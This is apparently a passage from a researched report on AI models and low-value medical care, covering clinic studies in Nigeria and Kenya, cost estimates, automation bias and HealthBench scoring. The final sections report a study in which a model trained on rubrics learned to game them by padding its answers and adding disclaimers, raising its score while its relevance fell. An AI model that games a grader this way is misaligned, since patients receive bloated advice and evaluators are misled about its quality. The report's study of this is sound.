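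For example, such an error could arise when a patient keeps asking about the return of a cancer, so the doctor writes that it is "unlikely", and a model takes this to mean that the doctor is actively considering the possibility.

The researchers took hospital records that predate language models and had a model reword one passage in each. In a second version, the model also inserted a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record and described it as possible or not yet excluded. Other models then summarised both versions. If the diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the second version, it had come from the insertion.

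The main summarising model, Gemma-4-26B, carried forward 24.6% of the inserted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Across six models, including Llama 3.3 from 2024, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The models almost always kept the wording tentative, as instructed, and stated the diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. They were therefore summarising faithfully, which may be why the two models with the most accurate summaries also carried forward the most inserted diagnoses. Standard measures of summary quality barely changed, so a hospital relying on them would probably miss the problem.

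A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries from the main model and judged 14 of the inserted diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of the 14 carried forward into the later summary, and the clinician rated 5 of those 7 as likely to prompt unnecessary investigation or change the patient's care. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of pairs in which the diagnosis did and did not carry forward, so 7 of 14 is not an estimate of how often this normally happens. The 5 of 7 figure is more informative but very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 96%.

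If the five-in-seven figure held for the main model generally, 12% to 18% of inserted diagnoses would reach a summary in a form likely to affect care. But the researchers planted these diagnoses themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often AI-written notes contain such diagnoses in practice. The clinician's ratings were also predictions, because no doctor used the summaries to treat a patient. Despite these limits, the experiment is the closest thing to a measured cascade for AI, in which a tentative phrase in one note leads a later reader to consider a test.

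### National spending

Bouck and colleagues cite an estimate, published in 2019, that low-value care costs the US health system $75.7 billion to $101.2 billion a year, roughly 2% to 3% of the country's health spending at the time. Bandovas and colleagues cite at least $270 billion for 2013, or about 9% of spending. Overuse is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds in six years, so the difference must come mostly from what each estimate counted. Both estimates describe care that people ordered before language models were widely used.

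Estimates of how many patients receive low-value care vary because a longer list of low-value services will include more patients. Writing for the American Heart Association, Kini, Breathett and colleagues state that nearly half of US patients receive at least one low-value test or procedure a year, compared with about 30% of the Medicare patients in the ABIM study.

Multiplying the cost gap in the NEJM AI study by the number of doctor visits does not give a credible forecast of what AI would add to national spending. The models' plans cost $314 per visit and the doctors' cost $97, a gap of $216 when calculated from the unrounded figures. Americans make roughly a billion visits to doctors' offices a year, so the total would be about $216 billion, more than twice the higher 2019 estimate for all low-value care.

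Most importantly, a recommendation costs nothing until someone acts on it. Dvir Aran, the study's lead author, told Stanford Health Policy that the systems offer "suggestions, not plans of care". According to TechTarget, the researchers warned that the full excess could follow if no clinician decided what to order. If doctors used AI plans in 20% of visits and accepted 10% of the extra cost, the total would be $4.3 billion, one-fiftieth of the figure from multiplying $216 by all visits. Both percentages are assumptions, and the estimate depends on them as much as on the $216.

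Multiplying by visits would count repeat recommendations as separate tests. A person who sees a doctor three times a year might get a recommendation for a cholesterol test each time, but would rarely have three tests. The calculation would also treat 200 notes from a public sample collection as typical of the whole country, although nobody chose them to represent American patients. Among the AI systems in the study, the same calculation gives $112 billion for the one whose recommendations cost the least and $502 billion for the one whose recommendations cost the most.

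Some of the extra spending would be worthwhile, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans added guideline-backed care that the doctor had missed. But the $216 excludes the additional drugs and any cascades, and it is based on Medicare prices, which are usually lower than those private insurers pay. The simple product could therefore be higher or lower than the actual cost of unnecessary care.

How doctors are paid may affect the cost of unnecessary recommendations as much as the models do. The USC Schaeffer Center summarises an argument that AI is more likely to raise total US health spending than to slow it in the short to medium term, because most providers still earn a fee for each service. A clinic that profits from blood tests has little financial reason to remove them from a model's plan, whereas a clinic that receives a fixed sum per patient has to pay for them itself. This is an economic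 argument rather than a measurement, but it implies that the same model could cost one health system far more than another.

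## Do the extra recommendations reach patients when a clinician decides?

Some of the extra recommendations do reach patients. In the most detailed study, health workers in Nigeria adopted about a third of the changes that GPT-4 (2023) suggested. They were nearly as likely to accept a suggestion about tests when it moved their plan away from a doctor's as when it moved their plan closer. But the total number of tests hardly rose, and two larger studies in Kenya found no sign that advice from GPT-4o (2024) led clinicians to prescribe more.

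The models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier, because new models come out faster than clinical trials can be run and published. They also did less than the systems in the NEJM AI study, which wrote whole plans. In the Nigerian and Kenyan clinics, a clinician wrote the plan and the model commented on it.

### Second opinions in two Nigerian clinics

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a version of GPT-4, now an old model, at two private clinics in the city of Kano from January to May 2025. Each of the 660 patients first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma. These workers are often the main source of care in understaffed public clinics. The health worker questioned and examined the patient, drafted a plan, received feedback on it from GPT-4, and could then revise it.

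A doctor at the clinic examined the patient separately and decided what to do, so neither version affected the patient's treatment. That evening or the next day, the doctor rated the health worker's two versions without knowing which one had been revised. Unlike people who grade a plan from notes alone, these doctors had met the patient. Staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the doctor had not ordered them, so the researchers could check whether the tests in each plan would have found anything.

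After reading GPT-4's comments, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. They reported that the comments had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. The on-site doctors saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the draft plans, and the share was only 0.9 percentage points lower after GPT-4's advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They judged the draft and revised plans equally harmful for 51% of patients and preferred each about equally often for the rest.

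A few smaller changes were statistically significant. With GPT-4's advice, the share of plans that lacked a needed drug fell from 38.3% to 35.8%, and the share that lacked needed instructions for the patient fell from 41.1% to 38.9%. But the number of tests that the doctors thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients, while the share of plans with an incorrect or unnecessary drug stayed at about 21%.

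Bias against AI is unlikely to explain the disappointing ratings, because the doctors tended to rate a plan more favourably if they believed that AI had helped with it. When they guessed which version had been revised, they were right 58% of the time, slightly better than chance.

### Fewer malaria tests, more of the others

The laboratory results show more clearly how GPT-4's advice affected testing. The table gives the number of tests in each set of plans and, in brackets, how many found the condition. It covers only patients in the age and sex groups that the researchers screened, and some patients never took the test, so their results are unknown.

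| Test | Draft plans | Plans revised after GPT-4's advice | On-site doctors' plans | Patients found to have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 364 (13) | 334 (12) | 147 (9) | 15 |
| Urinary tract infection | 31 (2) | 46 (3) | 15 (3) | 15 |
| Anaemia | 48 (4) | 75 (5) | 22 (4) | 49 |
| All three | 443 (19) | 455 (20) | 184 (16) | 79 |

Across the three conditions, the old model's advice added 12 tests, an increase of 3%. Where the result was known, the revised plans contained 14 more negative tests and one more positive test than the drafts. Abaluck and colleagues found no significant improvement in detection of any of the conditions, or in whether patients with them would have received the right treatment.

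Most of the excess was in the drafts the health workers wrote before GPT-4 commented. They had ordered 2.4 times as many of these tests as the doctors, mainly because they wanted to test more than half of the patients for malaria. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, and fewer than 3% of the patients had it. A good second opinion would have removed many more than 30 of the malaria tests.

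Few of the additional tests were positive. Of the 24 additional anaemia tests with a known result, one (4%) was positive, whereas 11% of all patients screened for anaemia had it. GPT-4's advice therefore did no better than choosing patients from that group at random, and possibly worse, though 24 tests are too few to be sure. One of the 14 additional urine tests was positive. At about 50 cents each, tests could be worthwhile even if few are positive, but that price doesn't include the patient's time or any antibiotics prescribed after a false positive.

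The instructions to GPT-4 may explain why testing fell for malaria but rose for anaemia and urinary infections. They told the model to recommend a malaria test only if nothing else explained the fever. For anaemia, they told it to test patients with chronic fatigue, dizziness or lack of energy, which are common complaints. They gave no specific rule for urinary infections, only a general instruction to avoid low-value care. This fits the Annals study, in which newer models did best where a precise rule specified what to leave out. But the Nigerian researchers did not vary the instructions, so this explanation is a guess.

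Health workers could also misapply good advice. For one patient who had malaria, GPT-4 advised the health worker to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test from the plan but kept the drug.

### How well the health workers chose

The researchers used GPT-5 to sort GPT-4's suggestions by whether each would bring the plan closer to the on-site doctor's or move it further away. GPT-4 had made 3.8 suggestions per patient, although its instructions asked for two or three short sentences. About 53% of the suggestions would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. The table, calculated from the study's averages, shows how often the health workers followed GPT-4's suggestions.

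| Subject of GPT-4's suggestion | Suggestions per 100 patients | Followed if it pointed towards the doctor's plan | Followed if it pointed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 97 | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 92 | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 64 | 34% | 11% |
| All, including what to ask or examine | 376 | 37% | 34% |

The health workers were fairly good at rejecting GPT-4's poor suggestions about what to tell the patient and somewhat good at rejecting its poor drug suggestions, but they showed almost no ability to tell its good test suggestions from its bad ones. This may be because a needless test rarely looks like a mistake. A health worker who knows that naproxen can upset the stomach has a reason to refuse it, but no comparable reason to refuse a urine test.

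The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard, and some suggestions that differed from it may have been improvements. But the laboratory results, which do not depend on the doctor's opinion, also show that the additional tests seldom found anything.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 made unnecessary recommendations because it lacked information. They ran it again on the same draft plans, but replaced the health worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the doctor's. Per 100 patients, GPT-4's suggestions about tests that would bring the draft closer to the doctor's plan rose from 37 to about 47, and those that would move it further away fell from 49 to 42. Its suggestions about drugs hardly changed. Poor information therefore caused some of GPT-4's bad advice about tests, but most of it remained. The doctors' notes were probably incomplete too, so the comparison may understate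 the effect of poor information.

### Why remote reviewers saw a larger gain

Three academic doctors in Kano also judged the plans from the written records. Two of them reviewed each of 59 patients, whom the researchers had chosen because the on-site doctor had rated the draft as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the versions. The reviewers did not know which version was which either.

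They were much more impressed with the plans that health workers had revised after GPT-4's advice. They found errors in 63% of the drafts, and the share was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. They also judged the revised plan to be the less harmful of the two 25 percentage points more often than the draft. The on-site doctors, rating the same 59 patients, preferred the revised plans 7 points less often than the drafts. That 7-point difference is imprecise (95% confidence interval about −30 to +16 points), so part of the disagreement between the two groups could be chance.

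According to Abaluck and colleagues, patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seem to account for the difference. In one example, a health worker planned to give naproxen to a woman with a sore leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. In its feedback, GPT-4 advised measuring her blood pressure again and, if it stayed high, treating it before giving naproxen, which can raise it further.

To someone reading the record, the patient's blood pressure of 163/107 is the most alarming finding, and a plan that ignores it looks negligent. But a doctor who had met a patient like her might know that she had come about her leg and was unlikely to take blood pressure tablets for years. GPT-4's prompt also included a warning that vital signs were hard to measure accurately at the clinic, and an instruction to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease.

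The remote reviewers may have been right. They had more training than the on-site doctors, and untreated high blood pressure causes strokes. The study cannot show whether the reviewers understood the long-term risk better or knew less about the patients. Either way, an extra recommendation that addresses something in the record will tend to impress someone reading it, and scoring rubrics may create apparent gains in the same way.

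### A background check in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a similar tool in routine care, where the clinicians' decisions did reach patients. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. The first version of the tool worked only when a clinician pressed a button. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then gave a general consultation that might include recommendations for further tests or referrals, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026).

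The later version, AI Consult, runs in the background and comments on what the clinician has entered. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can leave the plan unchanged.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had assigned to clinicians at random. Independent physicians rated the records from a sample of visits. Clinicians helped by GPT-4o, an old model, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 10% fewer errors in choosing tests, counting both inappropriate and missing tests. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in testing errors is 1% to 19%, so the effect on testing may have been very small.

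Some alerts led clinicians to remove unnecessary drugs. One clinician had prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea and no sign of parasites, but deleted the prescription after a red alert from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Other changes added drugs or tests. After another red alert from GPT-4o, a clinician withdrew a tablet containing a steroid from a patient with a cold, but prescribed two other medicines in its place. A third clinician had ordered a urine test for vaginal itching. After a suggestion from GPT-4o that a swab would be more relevant, the clinician added the swab and kept the urine test.

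Alerts from the older model, GPT-4o, were also a poor guide to whether the tests were right. The physicians found errors in the choice of tests in 29% of visits where its final rating of the tests was red, 33% where it was yellow and 31% where it was green. Its treatment ratings were much more informative. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment rating was red and 34% where it was green.

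Part of the improvement may have been in the records. Clinicians who had GPT-4o wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study, and their largest gain was a 32% reduction in errors in the patient's recorded history. The raters, like the remote reviewers in Nigeria, saw only the notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. At follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had GPT-4o were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

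The study also gives a reason why clinicians keep unnecessary drugs in a plan. Patients who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate drugs (12.3%). Evidently, an unnecessary prescription can satisfy a patient who expected one.

### Antibiotics, diabetes tests and cost

A later trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed patients more closely. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. About half of the officers used AI Consult, which still ran on GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult,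 but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The trial also measured several kinds of care that clinicians often overuse or that models tend to add.

| Measure | With AI Consult (GPT-4o, 2024) | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients who received antibiotics | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
| Average spending on antibiotics per patient | $3.71 | $3.85 |
| Antimalarial prescriptions without a positive test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
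| Patients judged at risk of diabetes and tested for it | 74 of 2,904 (2.5%) | 92 of 2,896 (3.2%) |
| New diagnoses of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |

Every figure is slightly lower with GPT-4o's help, although chance could explain most of the differences. The diabetes row is the most relevant to the NEJM AI study, in which newer models often added a blood sugar test. If GPT-4o had led the Kenyan clinicians to do the same, the share of patients tested should have risen. The trial therefore gives some evidence that a tool can comment on thousands of plans without causing a large increase in routine blood tests, at least when its developers have tuned it to flag only likely errors.

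After adjustment, the saving on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient, and running GPT-4o cost 4 cents. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software. GPT-4o did not clearly change how many feverish patients received antibiotics, so Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper drugs.

Clinicians in this trial seem to have ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of GPT-4o's red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their decision was justified in only 28%. The advice did better in the panel's review than in the Nigerian comparison, but red alerts cover only the problems GPT-4o rated most serious, and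 the panel judged from records.

An additional check can also matter a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credited AI Consult with helping her notice a heart murmur in an infant. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Listening to a child's chest takes a minute and costs nothing, so one discovery like this could justify many examinations that find nothing.

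In the first Kenyan study, the median time clinicians spent on a visit was 16.4 minutes with the 2024 model and 13.0 minutes without it. But in the later Kenyan trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

### Experiments with written cases

Two experiments with written cases had more encouraging results than the Nigerian study, but both used old models. Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in Nature Medicine in 2025, in which 67 attending physicians and 25 residents worked through five complex cases based on real patients. Some used their normal references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, while others could also use GPT-4. NEJM Clinician reports that the physicians with GPT-4 made significantly better management decisions. They scored about 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. Some of that gain could have come from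 longer lists of recommendations, depending on how the answers were scored.

The best evidence that AI advice can reduce unnecessary treatment is an experiment published in 2025 in the Journal of Health Economics, which measured such treatment directly. In simulated consultations, 196 physicians from a hospital in Wuhan, China, could prescribe up to two of five treatments, only one of which was best. In some consultations, they also saw a diagnosis and a specific recommendation from ChatGPT 4.0, an old model that had answered about 74% of the relevant exam questions correctly.

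The physicians earned money under one of three payment schemes, and their choices also determined a donation to a charity for patients:

- Flat: the physician earned the same however many treatments they prescribed.
- Progressive: the physician earned more for each additional treatment.
- Regressive: unnecessary treatments reduced both the physician's pay and the donation.

Advice from the old model, ChatGPT, lowered the probability of unnecessary treatment under all three payment schemes, by 10.9 to 25.7 percentage points. The reduction was largest under flat pay, in both absolute and relative terms. The relative reduction there was 80%, which implies that the probability fell from about 32% to about 6%. The reduction was smaller when physicians earned more by prescribing more. The advice also raised the probability of choosing the best treatment by 9.8 to 13.3 points.

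This result differs from the Nigerian one partly because the physicians saw fewer suggestions. ChatGPT 4.0 gave them one specific recommendation per patient, while GPT-4 in Nigeria gave nearly four. With only one recommendation, the model could not add a second drug or a panel of blood tests. A physician who was unsure between two treatments, and would otherwise have prescribed both, could use the recommendation to choose one.

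The task also had a known best answer, which made lack of knowledge more important than it often is in practice. In a parallel experiment with 120 medical students, limited knowledge explained more of the unnecessary treatment than money, concern for the patient or defensive medicine did, but in the ABIM study of real patients, knowledge mattered little. A chatbot that supplies missing knowledge will help less when a doctor already knows that a scan is pointless and orders it to reassure the patient.

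### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's judgement without checking it properly. It can lead a doctor to make errors of commission, such as ordering an MRI for the office worker with back pain because it was on the model's list, and errors of omission, such as overlooking her fever because the model did not mention it.

The Nigerian health workers ignored about two-thirds of what GPT-4 suggested, but the suggestions about tests that they accepted were hardly better than those they rejected. Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions about tests, of which 43 are helpful and 57 are not, roughly the proportions for GPT-4 in Nigeria. If a clinician accepts 48% of the helpful ones and 45% of the others, as the health workers did with the old model's advice, about 21 helpful and 26 unhelpful suggestions enter the plan. The share that is helpful rises only from 43%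 to 45%. A clinician who accepted 80% of the helpful suggestions and 10% of the others would keep 34 helpful and 6 unhelpful ones, raising the share to 85%. Requiring a clinician's approval reduces unnecessary care in both cases, but in the first it removes useful care at almost the same rate.

The acceptance rate also affects cost. In the NEJM AI study, the newer models' plans cost $216 more per visit than the doctors'. The Nigerian health workers accepted 45% of the old model's unhelpful suggestions about tests. If doctors accepted the same share of the extra $216, they would add $97 per visit and double the cost of their own plans. Fully trained doctors would probably accept less, but no study has measured how much of such a plan they would keep.

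Clinicians also seem to rely on AI most where they are least able to check it. In the Wuhan experiment, a recommendation from ChatGPT 4.0 made physicians 26 to 28 percentage points more likely to prescribe that option, and the old model's influence was stronger in areas of medicine they knew less well. This is sensible if the model is usually right, but it also means that doctors are more likely to accept a needless test from another specialty than one from their own.

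Managers can increase this reliance. At first, Penda clinicians who could see GPT-4o's alerts ended 35% to 40% of visits with the alert still red, about the same share as clinicians who could not see them. Penda then coached the clinicians who saw the alerts and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues', and the rate fell to about 20%. This pressure probably did more good than harm, because the expert panel in the later trial considered most of the 2024 model's red alerts appropriate. With a model that recommended too much, the same pressure would lead to more patients getting unnecessary care.

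A study could check for automation bias more directly by adding a few plainly unnecessary tests to a model's advice and counting how many the doctors order. Some doctors should write their own plan first, as in Nigeria, and others should start from the model's plan. The second group would probably keep more of the unnecessary tests, because they would have to find a reason to delete each one.

### When patients act on the advice alone

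Much less is known about people who consult a chatbot without a clinician. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios to handle as if they were at home. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose how urgently to seek care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, and the rest used whatever source they normally would, mostly internet search.

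On their own, these older models from 2024 named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people who didn't use them. In a sample of 30 conversations, more than half of the participants left important details out of their first message.

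The participants were also poor at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The older models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Like the Nigerian health workers, they discarded many of an old model's suggestions, but the proportion that were correct stayed nearly the same.

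Participants tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, whether or not they had used one of the 2024 models, so their mistakes did not lead mainly to too much care. The study included no questions about tests or drugs, so it cannot show whether chatbots lead people to seek unnecessary ones. In most health systems, the office worker could not order her own MRI, but she could ask her doctor for one, and doctors often agree. She could also buy supplements, painkillers and, in some countries, blood tests or antibiotics without seeing a doctor.

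## How do scoring rubrics treat advice that is correct but irrelevant?

Most medical rubrics give far more points for content an answer should include than they subtract for content it should leave out. Advice that is sound in general but irrelevant to the patient therefore usually loses no points, and longer answers tend to score higher. OpenAI now subtracts points for length in HealthBench, its medical benchmark, but this does little to discourage unnecessary scans, which a model can recommend in a few words. A rubric can also penalise unnecessary care directly, although such penalties are difficult to write well.

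### Scoring the two back pain plans

Clinicians build a rubric by writing criteria for a particular case and assigning points to each one. A grader, either a doctor or a language model, then decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the total points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

Suppose that a rubric for the office worker with back pain has four criteria:

- advises her to keep moving (5 points)
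- lists the symptoms that should bring her back (5 points)
- suggests an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen (4 points)
- explains that this kind of pain usually improves within a few weeks (4 points)

The short plan does not explain the outlook, so it earns 14 of the 18 points, or 78%. If the long plan uses its extra length to explain the outlook, it earns all 18 points, even though it includes an MRI and a blood panel that the patient does not need.

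A rubric with only positive points measures recall, weighted by the importance of each item, so adding something to a plan can never lower its score. The ranking changes if the clinicians subtract 6 points for the MRI and 3 for the blood panel.

| Rubric | Short plan | Long plan |
|---|---|---|
| Positive points only | 14/18 = 78% | 18/18 = 100% |
| Penalty for the blood panel only | 14/18 = 78% | 15/18 = 83% |
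| Penalties for the MRI and the blood panel | 14/18 = 78% | 9/18 = 50% |

The long plan starts 4 points ahead, so it still scores higher if its penalties total less than 4. The clinicians also have to anticipate which unnecessary items a plan will include. If the long plan had included a CT scan and a urine test instead of the MRI and the blood panel, it would score 100% on all three versions of the rubric.

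A model answers without access to the rubric, but guessing can still raise its average score. Suppose an extra recommendation has a 10% chance of meeting a 4-point criterion and a 2% chance of triggering a 6-point penalty. It then adds an average of 0.28 points (0.1 × 4 − 0.02 × 6), although 88% of such recommendations have no effect on the score.

### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' documentation for a public version of the test. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). The model being tested answers the user's last message, and GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each criterion (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities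 of health AI systems*, 2025).

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the details of the scoring. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and the score for one conversation is

score = (sum of the points of every criterion met, positive or negative) / (sum of the positive points available).

The back pain example uses the same formula. A model's overall score is its average over all conversations, or zero if the average is negative. The denominator counts only positive points, so a penalty lowers the score less when the rubric has more of them. The six-point penalty for a needless MRI lowered the long plan's score by 33 percentage points on an 18-point rubric, but would lower it by only 10 on a 60-point rubric.

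Inspect Evals divides the criteria among five aspects of quality, which HealthBench calls axes: completeness (39%), accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication quality (8%) and instruction following (4%). No axis is specifically for unnecessary care. A physician could penalise the office worker's MRI under accuracy or context awareness, but would have to think of it when writing the rubric.

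HealthBench has many negative criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 HealthBench criteria to the AI-written summaries that Google shows above search results, and 12,218 of those criteria (30%) described content to avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sorted a sample of criteria by what they check. Weighted by points, criteria that reward the presence of something made up 76.1% of the sample, and those that check for the absence of errors or unwanted content made up 22.5%.

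Neither analysis separates unnecessary tests and drugs from factual errors. Mahmoud and colleagues give two examples of absence criteria, and both concern factual errors, such as listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. The share of HealthBench that penalises unnecessary recommendations is therefore unknown, but it is probably much smaller than 22.5%.

Some positive criteria could reward irrelevant advice. In the same analysis, 18.6% of the weight was for safety content, such as advice to see a health professional. Many of the users in these conversations presumably do need to see one, but a model that gives this advice to everybody will get most of those points. *Does the Citation Matter?* also tested leaving out all criteria about seeking or referring to care. About 7% of the summaries then had no criteria left for accuracy or completeness.

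Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with a woman who has type 2 diabetes and is afraid of insulin needles. The sample rubric offers 22 points and deducts 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. The sample answer gets all 22 points, and it would get the same score if it also recommended a thyroid test and a heart scan, because neither penalty covers irrelevant advice.

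On HealthBench, physicians who answered without AI scored 13%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 60%. Part of the reason may be that doctors write less. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, the clinicians' answers averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for typical model answers. A 94-word answer has little room to meet 11 criteria, even if it contains everything the patient needs. The HealthBench scores do not separate the effect of brevity from the effect of worse advice.

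### Subtracting points for length

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so a model can raise its score by writing more without becoming more useful. OpenAI therefore adjusts its scores for length, both on the original benchmark and on HealthBench Professional, a newer version about tasks for clinicians. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

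adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000),

where s is the original score, ℓ is the length of the answer in characters and c is a constant for each version. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. Every 500 extra characters cost 2.99 percentage points on the original HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional.

The adjustment changes which models score highest. The table shows scores on the original HealthBench, taken from the GPT-6 Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

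| Model | Unadjusted score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest unadjusted score of the four models and the lowest adjusted score. Without the adjustment, GPT-6 Astra would seem worse than a model released a year earlier. The adjustment also reverses a ranking on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. The lengths reported in *KMed-31B Technical Report* imply that KMed-31B scored about 42 before the adjustment and GPT-5.6 Sol about 39. After the adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.

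But the adjustment counts characters, and an unnecessary test can be named in very few. "MRI of the lower spine" has 22 characters, so including it would lower the score of the office worker's plan by 0.13 percentage points on the original HealthBench. A 300-character explanation of why she does not need a scan would lower it by 1.8 points, about 14 times as much.

Developers can also shorten answers without removing any recommendations. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system adapted to the length penalty of HealthBench Professional. Its developers told it to cut filler and introductory sentences but never to drop drug names, doses, warning signs or possible diagnoses. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which is worth 4.7 percentage points under the penalty. The shorter answers may be easier to read, but they would contain as many unnecessary recommendations as before.

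*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) awards only positive points but gives a score of zero for any safety-critical error. Under that rule, the office worker's long plan would score either 100% or 0%, depending on whether the benchmark classifies a needless MRI as a safety-critical error. Its length adjustment treats the median length of the ten tested models' answers as normal, so if all ten recommend too much, the excess becomes part of the norm.

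*ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria for every case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. This prevents a model from earning points for a few easy items. But a good plan for a simple complaint may contain only three or four items, so a concise answer could score zero.

### What a model learns from a rubric

Rubric scores influence how developers judge their models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers and that their feedback becomes rubrics for measuring progress. Some researchers also train models directly on rubric scores, so any gap in the rubric can affect what the model writes.

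Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric. No criterion deducted points, and 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded including something. Three newer models then compared the model's answers from before and after training. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

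The judges also rated particular qualities from 1 to 7. The table gives their average ratings of the 2024 model before and after training, first on questions like those in the training set and then on HealthBench.

| Quality | Similar questions, before and after | HealthBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
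| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

On the similar questions, the 2024 model's answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model also learned to add safety disclaimers, and its share of the points for them rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

This 2024 model's HealthBench score rose from 21.2% to 30.8%, but its answers also grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. With OpenAI's length adjustment, the scores would be 20.8% and 22.2%, reducing the gain from 9.6 points to 1.4.

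The experiment is good evidence that training on a rubric can make answers more complete but less relevant. The imbalance between positive and negative criteria may have been the cause, but the researchers did not test this by training a second copy on a more balanced rubric. The judges of relevance were also language models, instructed to mark down padding. Nobody counted the tests and drugs in the answers, so the effect on unnecessary care is an inference.

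Automated graders make further mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with the majority vote of the three newer models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap grader from 2024, wrongly credited answers on 10.3% of the medical criteria, while the newer GPT-OSS-120B did so on 4.8%. About a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. In most of the others, the grader credited the answer for something it did not say or for matching only the general topic of the criterion.

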